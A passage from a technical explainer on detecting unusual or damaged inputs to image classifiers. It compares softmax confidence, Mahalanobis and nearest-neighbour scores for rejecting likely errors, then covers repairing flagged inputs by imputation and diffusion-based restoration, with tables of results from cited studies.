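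Calibration, which adjusts confidence values until they match how often the classifier is right, does little to close the gap. If it lowers one answer's confidence from 99% to 85% and another's from 90% to 70%, the less confident answer is still rejected first. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common method that divides the network's outputs by a constant before the softmax, improved calibration but not the ranking of answers by confidence. Methods that used more information from the features, or combined several models, did better. Calibration is still useful for Chow's rule because the rule compares the probability of a right answer with a cost.

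### What detection scores respond to

A feature distance ranks inputs by how unusual they are, but the most unusual inputs may not be the ones the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD image set to separate the effect of new classes from the effect of changes in appearance.

Some earlier test sets took their images from different sources than ImageNet, so a score could reflect the style of the photographs instead of the unfamiliar object. Others contained known classes by mistake. One included "pastry dough" as a new class, although "dough" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

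Yang and colleagues drew their new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes came, so both sets of images were gathered in the same way. They removed the 1,000 classes and every category broader or narrower than one of them. They also removed all living things, because categories such as "herbivore" contain cattle without being linked to them in the hierarchy. They excluded classes that a network might reasonably treat as variants of known ones, as a classifier of dogs and vehicles might treat a cat. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six hours checking images, to avoid pairs that people confuse, such as violin and viola. This left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

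They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks of older designs, such as ResNet and DenseNet. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the scores. The largest logit is the highest number the network computes for any class before the softmax. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of clean data.

| Score | New classes vs clean images | New classes vs corrupted images | Wrong or new-class vs correct, under corruption |
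|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.808 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.769 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.707 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.571 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.519 |

No score beat softmax confidence by a full point at detecting new classes when differences in appearance were kept small. ViM had beaten it by 4.3 points on an earlier set of new-class images from another source. The middle column shows how strongly corruption affects the distances. A value below 0.5 means that a corrupted photograph of a known object usually gets a more abnormal score than a clean photograph of an unknown object.

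The last column matters most for accepted accuracy. It measures how well each score separates corrupted images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong and from images of new classes. Softmax confidence did this fairly well, the Mahalanobis distance did only a little better than chance, and the nearest-neighbour distance was close to chance.

Yang and colleagues also set each score's threshold to reject 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many correctly classified images it rejected.

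| Score | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

These thresholds are much stricter than usual. They rejected 92% of the right answers on corrupted images, which would make the screen useless to most operators. They also rejected nearly 60% of correctly classified clean images, far more than a screen set to a 5% false-alarm rate would. The distances separate new classes from known ones poorly, so a threshold strict enough to catch most new classes also rejects many correct answers.

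The largest logit detected new classes slightly better than softmax confidence because it ranked misclassified images of known classes as more normal. It was no better at separating new classes from correctly classified images, with an AUROC of 0.863 against 0.869 for softmax confidence. This ranking raises the score on a new-class benchmark, because the misclassified images do belong to known classes, but it doesn't help an operator who wants fewer errors and would prefer to reject them.

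Visual distance from the training images did not fully explain why the scores reacted to changes in appearance. Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure how far each image was from the closest ImageNet photograph. At equal distances, ViM and two other scores detected renditions of known objects more easily than new classes. For softmax confidence, the difference was not statistically significant.

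Their last check used five ResNet-50 networks with random, untrained weights. These networks have learned nothing about any class, so they argued that a sound score should have an AUROC of 0.5 on every image set. The AUROC was about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but blurred images scored as unusual and noisy ones as more normal than clean photographs. A score's response to damage therefore comes partly from the network's structure and the image's statistics. This is a problem when looking for new classes. When looking for damage, the response to blur may be useful, but the response to noise is in the wrong direction.

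### Do the results hold for recent networks?

Softmax confidence usually still separates right answers from wrong ones better than a distance does, but how much better depends heavily on the network. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested this on 75 sets of corrupted images and two sets of other unusual photographs and renditions, all from known classes. The table gives average AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones.

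| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

On ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score was 5 points worse than softmax confidence. On the transformer ViT-B/16 it was worse than guessing, so misclassified images tended to lie closer to the clean data than correctly classified ones. This transformer was trained with the augreg recipe, like the one on which Müller and Hein found that the unscaled Mahalanobis score was very good at detecting new classes. A strong result on new classes is therefore weak evidence that a score will find errors well.

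Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, found the distances more competitive on EVA, a very large vision transformer. They measured the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, and rescaled it so that 0 means inputs are rejected in the ideal order and 1 means the method is no better than rejecting at random. On clean, corrupted and sketched images of known classes, softmax confidence scored 0.26 and both distances scored 0.28. With a ResNet-50, softmax confidence scored 0.23, while the distances scored 0.98 and 0.94, barely better than rejecting at random.

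When Heng and Soh added images from new classes to the test, the distances overtook softmax confidence on EVA, scoring 0.19 each against 0.26 (lower is better), but still did worse on a CLIP model. On EVA, the gap between the two largest logits, another output-based score, did about as well as the distances in this test and clearly better when all the images came from known classes. An operator with a recent network should therefore compare a distance with both the logit gap and softmax confidence.

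### Should a screen flag every unusual input?

Researchers disagree about what a screen is for. Some want it to catch only inputs that the classifier will get wrong. They argue that the purpose of rejection is to prevent errors, so rejecting a blurred photo of a dog that the network recognises throws away a correct answer. Their definition depends only on whether the answer is right, so they don't have to decide how much blur makes an image out-of-distribution. Yang and colleagues see a separate use for detecting new classes, such as collecting images for a system that keeps learning, but they count rejecting a correctly classified corrupted image as a failure.

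Medical-imaging researchers have argued for flagging unfamiliar objects in an image even when the diagnosis is right, because it may be right for the wrong reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this on the ruler photographs described earlier and on 228 breast ultrasound images with written annotations. Neither rulers nor annotations appeared in the training images. They covered each ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and ran the network again. Some diagnoses were correct only while the object was visible.

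Screening by confidence made the remaining diagnoses more accurate, but it hardly reduced the proportion of images with rulers or annotations. Among the images with these objects that passed screening, a larger share than before were diagnosed correctly only because of the object. These diagnoses count as correct when measuring accuracy, but they could be wrong at another hospital where rulers appear with different diagnoses.

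By contrast, the Mahalanobis score removed more of the images with rulers or annotations, but the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate than with no screen at all. Neither score was good at detecting wrong diagnoses in these images. Across two networks and both image types, the AUROC for this task was 0.52 to 0.62 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.62 to 0.66 for softmax confidence.

Anthony and colleagues add that an object that is hard to detect may still lower the classifier's accuracy. Across different colours of ink on skin, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how easily the Mahalanobis score detected the ink. They conclude that a screen should catch ink that clearly lowers accuracy, even in colours that are hard to detect.

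Li and colleagues object to both kinds of score. A classifier's features and outputs are trained to tell known classes apart, so they may lack the information needed to recognise an input from a different source. On this view, some errors will remain however the score uses those values. An input can also look anomalous just because it is rare in the training data, even if it comes from the same source as the rest.

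The choice depends largely on whether the operator has labelled examples of the unusual inputs and expects future ones to be similar. If so, the operator can use Chow's rule to decide. In the surgical-ink experiment described earlier, the network was wrong on 58 of 130 marked lesions, so rejecting all of them would be worthwhile if a rejection did less than 45% as much harm as an error. Without such examples, or if the link between the object and the diagnosis may change, measured accuracy is a poor guide and the case for flagging everything unusual is stronger. It is stronger still when the problem is easy to fix, for example by moving a ruler and taking another photograph.

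### Combining distance and confidence

Since distance and confidence detect different problems, a system can use both. Anthony and Kamnitsas first rejected images with a high Mahalanobis distance, then those with low confidence. Diagnoses of the remaining images were more accurate, and fewer of those images contained rulers or annotations, but the system rejected more images in total.

A single combined score can avoid some of these rejections, because high confidence can make up for a slightly unusual image. Guoxuan Xia and Christos-Savvas Bouganis proposed a rule of this kind called SIRC. Written as an anomaly score, it is

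s(x) = (1 − p) × (1 + e^(−b(v − a)))

Here p is the softmax confidence and v is a measure of the features that is lower for unusual inputs, such as the sum of their absolute values. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average of v on clean inputs, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. The second factor is 1.05 for an input with average v and 8.4 for one five standard deviations below average. An answer with 95% confidence on the second input therefore ranks the same as an answer with 60% confidence on the first. But 99.9% confidence on the second ranks the same as 99.2% on the first, so the rule barely affects the most confident errors.

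Results with SIRC are mixed. In the tests by Shin and Kim, the better of two versions lowered the AUROC on ViT-B/16 from 0.854 to 0.847 and made almost no difference on the other two networks in the table above. They argue that most feature distances add little to confidence because both reflect how clearly an input belongs to a class. Their own rule, CANARY, therefore looks for unusual features in directions that contribute less to separating the classes:

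1. It finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them from every feature vector.
2. It measures the distance from what remains of a new input's features to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. It compares the distance and the confidence with those of correctly classified validation images. This gives two numbers between 0 and 1, u for confidence and t for distance, which are small when the input looks suspicious.
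4. It computes w ln u + (1 − w) ln t and rejects inputs for which the result is low. The weight w is chosen on clean labelled images.

The weight on confidence, w, ranged from 0.95 on networks whose confidence was already reliable to 0.70 on EfficientNet-B4. Suppose an input has higher confidence than 60% of correctly classified images, but also a larger distance than 99.9% of them. With w = 0.95, it ranks the same as an input at a typical distance with higher confidence than 43% of those images. With w = 0.70, the equivalent figure is 4%.

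CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as that of softmax confidence in 379 of 385 comparisons on five networks, and was never more than 0.0002 lower. The average AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.854 to 0.855 on ViT-B/16, from 0.853 to 0.858 on ConvNeXt-B and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4. CANARY can't catch an input whose features look typical of the wrong class. For a network with good confidence estimates, the main advantage of adding CANARY's distance is that it does almost no harm.

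### Likelihood-ratio scores

Heng and Soh try to approximate the best possible score, which is the ratio p_c(x) / p_w(x). Here p_c(x) is the probability density of input x among inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) is its density among those it gets wrong. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, rejecting the inputs with the lowest ratio catches the most errors for any given loss of right answers. Rejecting an input with a higher ratio instead would lose more right answers for each error caught.

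This order is the same as in Chow's rule. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

q / (1 − q) = (a / (1 − a)) × (p_c(x) / p_w(x))

so the inputs with the lowest ratio are also those with the lowest probability q of a right answer. With an accuracy of 86% and rejections that cost a third of an error, the operator should reject an input when q is below two thirds. The ratio is then below 0.33, meaning that the input is at least three times as typical of wrong answers as of right ones. Softmax confidence gives the ideal order if it equals q for every input, which real networks don't achieve.

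An ordinary distance estimates only how typical an input is of the reference data. Heng and Soh also estimate how typical it is of images the network gets wrong. They fit one set of class means and a covariance matrix to training images that the network classifies correctly, and another to those it misclassifies. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance to the first set minus the distance to the second. The nearest-neighbour version subtracts average log-distances in the same way. The Mahalanobis version ranks inputs in the ideal order if the features in each group are normally distributed, and the nearest-neighbour version approaches that order as the amount of data grows without limit.

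Subtracting the squared distance from the wrong answers changes which inputs the screen catches. Suppose one feature has mean 0 for right answers and mean 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An input at −3 has a squared distance of 9 from the right answers, so an ordinary distance screen would flag it. Its squared distance from the wrong answers is 25, so its new score is 9 − 25 = −16 and it passes easily. An input at 1.5 is fairly ordinary by distance but has a higher new score, 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. The new score helps to find familiar kinds of error, but it may let through strange inputs that don't resemble past errors.

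The table shows Heng and Soh's results for clean, corrupted and sketched images of known classes. Their scale runs from 0, for rejecting inputs in the ideal order, to 1, for rejecting them at random.

| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.226 | 0.264 | 0.479 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.207 | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.977 | 0.284 | 0.619 |
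| Mahalanobis ratio | 0.380 | 0.180 | 0.263 |
| Mahalanobis ratio plus logit gap | 0.195 | 0.157 | 0.193 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio plus logit gap | 0.202 | 0.166 | 0.187 |

The ratio greatly improved the Mahalanobis score on all three networks, but the logit gap alone was still better. Adding the two gave a further gain, largest on CLIP and small on ResNet-50. The method needs labelled images that the network gets wrong, and these are scarce when the network fits its training data very closely. On CLIP, the nearest-neighbour combination still helped slightly with 1% of the labelled images, while the Mahalanobis combination did much worse than the logit gap alone.

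### When there are too few reviewers

Many systems send rejected inputs to human reviewers. If the reviewers can check all 1,050 flagged inputs in the opening example and are always right, the number of correct answers rises from 8,600 to 8,945. If they can check only 300 a day, the result depends on what happens to the other 750.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen and no review | 8,600 | 1,400 | 0 |
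| Review 300 flagged inputs, withhold the rest | 8,195 | 1,055 | 750 |
| Review 300 flagged inputs at random, use the classifier for the rest | 8,699 | 1,301 | 0 |
| Review 300 flagged corrupted inputs, use the classifier for the rest | 8,750 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Review all 1,050 | 8,945 | 1,055 | 0 |

Withholding the unreviewed answers leaves users with 405 fewer right answers than having no screen. Reviewers would have to check at least 705 inputs a day to make up for the right answers the screen removes. If the unreviewed inputs wait in a queue instead, the queue grows by 750 a day. Using the classifier's answers for them avoids both problems but lets more errors through.

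When reviews are scarce, each should go to the input where it is most likely to correct an error. That favours ranking flagged inputs by a combined score or the logit gap rather than by distance alone. In the table, reviewing corrupted inputs instead of random flagged ones raises the number of errors corrected from about 99 to 150.

The operator can also set the threshold to match the reviewers' capacity. If they can review 300 of every 10,000 inputs, coverage must be at least 97%. Yu and Liu's method takes this minimum and a maximum error rate on accepted inputs. It tests candidate thresholds on held-out labelled inputs and discards any that might break either limit, allowing for chance variation. A threshold that passed 97.5% of 2,000 test inputs would be discarded, because at 95% confidence its true coverage could be as low as 96.8%. The method then picks the remaining threshold with the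 best guaranteed utility, or reports that none qualifies.

The method defines utility as the average value of the accepted answers minus a penalty for each rejection. An accepted answer can have zero value but not negative value, so the method accounts for the harm from errors only through the maximum error rate. If each right answer is worth 1 and rejections carry no penalty, utility in the example is 0.86 without the screen and 0.79 with it. If an operator set the maximum error rate too high, maximizing utility would therefore mean answering every input. The guarantees also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones, so a sudden rise in corrupted inputs could overwhelm the reviewers even with a certified threshold.

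Some flagged inputs shouldn't go to a reviewer at all. If ink covers the whole mole, only a new photograph will help.

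## Repairing flagged inputs by imputation

If ink covers only the edge of a mole, the operator may be able to repair the photograph instead of taking a new one. Unlike rejection, repair can turn a wrong classification into a right one, but it can also do the reverse.

### Why repair needs localisation

A single anomaly score for the whole input is enough to reject it, but to repair the input, an algorithm also has to identify which values are damaged. If the algorithm replaces too few values, the remaining damage can still mislead the classifier. If it replaces too many, it discards evidence the classifier could have used.

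False alarms are also harder to notice when flagged inputs are repaired instead of rejected. A doctor can still look at a clean photograph that a screen has rejected. But if a repair algorithm mistakes clean pixels for damaged ones, it overwrites true values with guesses, and nothing in the classifier's answer shows that this happened.

### Searching for the damaged part

*Data Imputation through the Identification of Local Anomalies* (Ozkan, Pelvan and Kozat, 2014) presents an early method for detecting, locating and repairing damage in inputs. The method assumes that the damage affects runs of neighbouring values, such as a covered area of an image, and that the damaged values reveal nothing about the true ones. It needs clean reference inputs but no examples of damage.

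The method repeatedly halves the list of values for a fixed number of levels. A 16 × 16 pixel image has 256 values, so six rounds of halving give 64 smallest parts, or leaves, of four pixels each. For each part, the method measures the distance to the K-th nearest neighbour among the same parts of the clean inputs, then computes the share of clean inputs whose own K-th neighbour is at least as far away. It labels the part anomalous if that share is at most τ.

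An anomalous part may just be unusual. To tell damage from rarity, Ozkan and colleagues assume that every piece of a damaged part is damaged too. Starting from the whole input, the search compares the label of each part with those of its two halves:

- If the part and both halves are anomalous, it declares the part corrupted and stops there.
- If the part is anomalous but both halves are normal, it treats the part as a rare combination of ordinary values and stops without declaring anything.
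- In all other cases it continues into both halves. It does this even when the part looks normal, because a little damage may not show in a large part.
- If it reaches an anomalous leaf, it declares the leaf corrupted.

The last rule detects more damage but also causes more false alarms. The method never marks the whole input as corrupted, because that would leave no values to base a repair on.

### The ranked Euclidean distance

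With the ordinary Euclidean distance, one extreme pixel can make every part that contains it anomalous, which says little about where the damage is. Ozkan and colleagues therefore proposed the ranked Euclidean distance, which ignores the largest deviations. To compare two vectors of d values, the method sorts their differences by size, from the smallest, δ₁, to the largest, δ_d, and uses only a share ρ of them:

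h_ρ(x, y) = √(δ₁² + … + δ_m²), where m is ρd rounded down

Suppose two vectors differ by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3. Their ordinary distance is 3.01, but with ρ = 0.75 the method drops the largest difference, which reduces the distance to 0.24. Damage must now affect at least two of the four values to make the part anomalous.

On images of handwritten digits, lowering ρ improved both detection and localisation. But the method also uses this distance to find clean inputs that resemble the damaged one, and a small ρ leaves few values to compare, so two digits can count as similar even though they differ greatly in the ignored values. Repairs got worse when ρ was below 0.5, and Ozkan and colleagues recommend a value between 0.5 and 0.75.

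### Filling in the damaged values

Once the search declares a part corrupted, the method repairs it using the part's sibling, the other half of the same larger part. It finds the K clean inputs whose values in the sibling are closest to those of the damaged input. It then picks the most typical of these over both halves together, as measured by the share used in the anomaly test, and copies that input's values into the damaged part. For example, it replaces a damaged half of a digit with the same half of a typical digit whose other half is similar.

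The method copies from one input instead of averaging several because an average of plausible images can be implausible. For example, if half the neighbours have a dark stroke slightly to the left and half have it slightly to the right, their average has a wide grey smear instead of a stroke.

### From the rate per part to the overall rate

A tree with 64 leaves has 127 parts, and false alarms accumulate over them. Since a part shares its values with its halves, the tests are strongly dependent. Ozkan and colleagues describe this dependence with one number, θ. For a clean input, every part has probability τ of being anomalous. Given the label of the part above it, the probability changes to

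a = (1 − θ)τ + θ if the part above is anomalous

b = (1 − θ)τ if the part above is normal

When θ = 1, each half has the same label as the part above it, and when θ = 0, the labels are independent. Given the label above them, the two halves' labels are independent.

Let A_i be the probability that the search declares no corruption within an anomalous part at level i of the tree, and N_i the same probability for a normal part. Then

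A_i = (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − a) A_(i+1) N_(i+1)

N_i = (b A_(i+1) + (1 − b) N_(i+1))²

In the first line, (1 − a)² is the chance that both halves are normal, so the search stops. The other term covers the case of one anomalous half, in which the search goes on and has to find nothing in either half. If both halves are anomalous, the search declares corruption, so that case adds nothing. One level above the leaves, the values are (1 − a)² and (1 − b)², because any anomalous leaf counts as corruption. At the top of the tree, A₀ has an extra term, a²A₁², because the method can't declare the whole input corrupted. The overall false-alarm rate is

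C = 1 − τA₀ − (1 − τ)N₀

The table applies these formulas to a tree with 64 leaves and τ = 1%.

| Dependence θ | Overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (halves copy the label above) | 1% |
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 27% |
| 0 (independent labels) | 46% |

Values of θ between 0.75 and 0.8 fitted the rates that Ozkan and colleagues measured on digits. So with τ = 1%, the method would overwrite something in about a quarter of clean digits. Most of these errors are small, since about three quarters begin in parts of eight pixels or fewer. To reduce the share of clean digits altered to 1%, τ would have to be about 0.03%. The digit experiments had 1,500 clean reference images, too few to test a part at a rate much below 1 in 1,500, so the share of clean digits altered could not have gone much below 2%.

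Ozkan and colleagues describe the overall rate as independent of the data, but this holds only for a given θ. They chose θ to match the digits, so other data may need a different value. An operator can avoid relying on the model by running the whole search on held-back clean inputs and lowering τ until the measured rate is acceptable.

### How much accuracy the repair recovered

Ozkan and colleagues tested the method on images of the digits 0 and 1. In about half of the 750 test images, they overwrote a random square, covering 10% to 50% of the image, with random pixel values. At false-alarm rates of 10% to 20%, the method detected about 90% of the corrupted images and about 80% of the corrupted pixels. A linear classifier correctly labeled 99.71% of the original digits, 90.57% of the corrupted ones and 96.85% of the repaired ones, so repair recovered about 69% of the lost accuracy.

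The repairs were much less impressive when measured in pixels. At best, with τ around 1%, they brought the corrupted images 12% closer to the originals. A typical stroke in roughly the right place is apparently enough to tell a 0 from a 1. At high values of τ, the method overwrote so many good pixels that the repaired images were further from the originals than the corrupted ones had been.

Ozkan and colleagues also tested the method on 11 data sets, overwriting 10% to 50% of the values in every test input. They compared it with a cruder method that cuts each input into 4 or 16 fixed segments, tests each segment once and fills the anomalous ones from the nearest clean neighbour. The table shows four of the data sets. The last three columns give the share of the lost accuracy that each method recovered, and a negative number means the repair lowered accuracy further.

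| Data set | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Tree | 4 segments | 16 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 88.7% | 62.6% | 77% | 54% | 65% |
| Breast cancer | 97.3% | 85.7% | 72% | 19% | 46% |
| Sonar | 75.5% | 70.4% | 40% | −26% | −38% |
| G241n | 85.6% | 77.5% | 18% | −19% | 35% |

The −26% on Sonar is a further loss of only 1.3 points of accuracy, because corruption had lowered accuracy by only 5 points, and the −26% has a standard error of 17 percentage points. The tree method improved average accuracy on all 11 data sets, although 16 fixed segments did better on G241n and one similar set. When Ozkan and colleagues kept the tree search but filled the gaps from the single nearest neighbour, the results were about as good, which suggests that most of the benefit came from localising the damage well. Every test input was corrupted, so these figures don't measure the harm that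 false alarms would do to entirely clean inputs.

### Missed values and overwritten values

Lowering the threshold leaves fewer bad values in the input but overwrites more good ones. *Conformal Prediction with Cellwise Outliers* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true value with a chosen probability such as 90%. The method tests each measurement in a new input and replaces the flagged ones with estimates, for example the average from clean data. It then replaces the same measurements in the calibration inputs, so that the calibration errors reflect the lost information.

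With a target of 90%, one version of the method guarantees that the interval contains the true value at least 80% of the time, no matter how it estimates the replacement values. The guarantee assumes that the tests catch every bad value and that each test uses only one measurement. The first assumption is hard to avoid, because Peng and colleagues proved that if a bad value stays in, a guarantee that holds for every model and data source can require intervals of unlimited width.

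Catching every bad value means flagging many good ones. In a simulation with 15 measurements per input, each with a 10% chance of contamination, a high threshold caught 98.7% of the bad values, and only 3.5% of the flagged values were good. A low threshold caught all the bad values, but 79% of the flagged values were good. The intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time in both cases, because the calibration inputs had lost the same measurements. A classifier trained only on complete inputs lacks this adjustment, so overwriting good values is riskier.

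### Restoration with diffusion models

Copying from a clean neighbour works for small digits, but no stored photograph will match the hidden part of a street scene. Recent methods generate the missing content with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA), from 2023, adds noise to a damaged photograph and then removes it, while keeping the coarse structure close to that of the input. The model generates the fine details based on its training on clean photographs.

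*SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) added guidance from the classifier, which itself stays unchanged. The method restores four versions of the image in parallel. As it removes the noise, it favours versions that the classifier gives a high probability of belonging to one of the classes it initially rated as likely. It then averages the classifier's probabilities for the original and restored images and picks the class with the highest average, which limits the harm of a bad restoration.

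The method was tested on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at its highest strength. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on some of these kinds of damage.

| Damage | No repair | DDA | SteeringTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 27.6% | 29.4% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
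| Fog | 21.4% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Changed brightness | 54.8% | 55.0% | 52.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 18.4% | 31.1% | 31.6% |

About 70% of the average gain comes from three kinds of noise. Noise changes fine detail, which the model replaces, whereas fog and frost change the coarse structure, which it is meant to preserve. In one example, the classifier labeled an unrepaired photograph of a salamander behind frost as a spider, with the right answer among its top five. DDA strengthened the frost pattern, and the classifier then answered "spider web", with the right answer no longer in its top 25.

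SteeringTTA was only half a point more accurate than DDA, on 500 photographs per kind of damage. Even when Yu and colleagues guided the restoration with the true label, average accuracy rose only to 33.5%, so better guidance alone would not help much. Among the damaged photographs, the classifier had the least trouble with those whose brightness had been changed, and restoration lowered its accuracy on them by 2 points. Restoration would probably also make the classifier mislabel some clean photographs it would otherwise get right.

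If the engineer knows what kind of damage to expect, a repair algorithm can estimate the damage along with the image. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for blur, distortion and patches that cover part of the image. Its algorithm searches for a clean image and a description of the damage that together reproduce the damaged input. The search favors slight damage and images that are realistic according to a diffusion model, so it tends to leave a clean input alone. On traffic signs that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, average accuracy was 70.8% after this repair, compared with 43.2% after a standard diffusion repair. For a blurred image, the engineer has to specify that the damage is blur, but not how strong it is.

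A restored image can look right to people and still differ from a real photograph in ways that affect the classifier. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes such a mismatch and a method, SDA, that addresses it by training the classifier further on images that have passed through a diffusion model.

### What repair costs on good inputs

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports results for repairing speckle, the grainy noise in radar images. The simplest repair, a box filter that replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it, recovered 47.6% of the loss caused by speckle. On clean inputs, it reduced the correlation used to measure quality by 0.0094. A trained corrector, which predicts a network's clean internal values from the noisy ones, recovered less of the loss and reduced the correlation on clean inputs more,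 by 0.0165.

In *Restore What Matters*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how restoration affects face recognition on a mixture of good and bad inputs. They used long-distance videos, in which air turbulence blurs and warps the face. For 63.5% of the videos in one of their test sets, the best match was the right person both before and after restoration, so restoring them brought no benefit. Restoration can also do harm, because the network fills in features typical of faces, such as symmetry, that the person in the video may not have.

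Their solution is a gate, a small classifier that looks at each video first. It skips restoration if it predicts that the video is already good or that restoration would push the right person down the list of matches. In a further version, they trained the restoration network to help the recognition network while keeping its images close to the original restorer's.

| Measure | No restoration | Restore all | With gate | Gate and joint training |
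|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person among top 20 matches | 87.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Same person correctly accepted | 62.6% | 63.5% | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| Missed identifications (lower is better) | 51.2% | 51.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

Restoring every image improved one measure and worsened the other two. The gate removed part of the harm, but leaving images unrestored still put the right person in the top 20 slightly more often until Guo and colleagues added joint training. These differences are all small. Training the restoration network on recognition alone visibly ruined the images and resulted in 52.5% missed identifications.

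A gate can also apply to only part of an image. In *STAR-FER* (2026), a method for recognising facial expressions at low resolution, one network selects which areas to restore and how much of the image they may cover. The classifier receives L + M(S − L), where L is the original image, S is the restored one, and M is a mask that is 1 in the selected areas and 0 elsewhere. Pixels outside the mask therefore keep their original values. *Think Before You Restore* (2026) uses a similar pixel-by-pixel gate for damaged Manchu manuscripts and trains it partly on how well it preserves intact areas.

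### Classifying from the remaining values

If the damaged values contain no information about the true ones, imputation can only estimate the true values from the remaining values and general knowledge of clean data. The repair therefore adds no information about the input, and the best possible classifier using the remaining values would be right at least as often as any classifier using the repaired input. Repair is useful mainly because the available classifier expects complete inputs.

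In a simulation by Ozkan and colleagues, filling in a missing measurement gave lower accuracy than ignoring it would have. They drew two measurements for each input from normal distributions with variance 1, with means 1 and −1 in one class and −1 and 1 in the other. A classifier given both measurements was right about 92% of the time. When they deleted the second measurement and filled it in, accuracy fell to at most 80.9%, because the filled-in values added noise that the classifier used as evidence. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time, which is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1.

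The correct calculation averages the classifier's probabilities over everything the missing values could be:

p(y | observed) = ∫ p(y | observed, missing) p(missing | observed) d(missing)

*Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that filling in the mean replaces the average prediction over a missing feature's possible values with the prediction at a single value. Suppose a missing blood value is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and the classifier gives a 90% probability of disease at either value but 10% at 6. The average prediction is 90%, but filling in the mean, 6, gives 10%.

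Computing the average requires a model of the missing values. If the classifier can be retrained, it is simpler to put a fixed value in each gap and give the classifier a second list that marks which values are real. According to *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026), a simple fill-in can lead to the best possible predictions if the classifier is flexible enough. Other methods leave the gaps unfilled. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes one that turns the known pixels of an incomplete image into a graph and classifies the graph.

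Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, apply this idea to photographs of cars behind foliage, smoke or rubble. Their system resembles the tree method in that it localises damage by comparing parts of the input with clean data, but it doesn't try to guess what is hidden:

1. It compares the features of each small patch with those of clean reference photographs, which gives an anomaly score for every pixel.
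2. It paints the pixels with high scores a uniform grey.
3. It estimates how much of the car is hidden from the average anomaly score.
4. It passes the greyed image to one of several classifiers, each trained on cars with a different amount of grey covering them.

Grey is better than the real obstacle because leaves and rubble have textures that draw the network's attention away from the car. Gijzen and colleagues plotted accuracy against how much of the car was hidden. With grey, the area under the curve was 23.7 points higher than for a classifier trained on unobstructed cars, and 18.5 points higher than for one trained on cars behind vegetation.

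Localisation works poorly when little of the car is visible. The AUROC for separating covered from uncovered pixels by anomaly score was 0.96 when vegetation covered 20% of the image, but 0.67 when it covered 80%. The system has no set false-alarm rate. It sets the threshold for each image with Otsu's method, which finds the value that best splits the scores into a high and a low group. Practically every image has such a value, so the system will grey out part of even a clean photograph. An operator could avoid this by running an ordinary screen first and masking only the photographs it flags.

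Some networks tolerate missing parts of an image without being trained separately for each amount missing. A classifier built on one version of *SiamJEPA* (2026), a network that processes images as patches, was right on 71.3% of complete images and 52.0% of images when it received only 10% of the patches. Covering half the image with a block of its average colour lowered accuracy further, to 43.5%. Removing patches may do less harm than covering them because the network doesn't have to process false content, but a block can also hide an object completely, while scattered patches show small parts of the whole image.

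### Repairs that invent evidence

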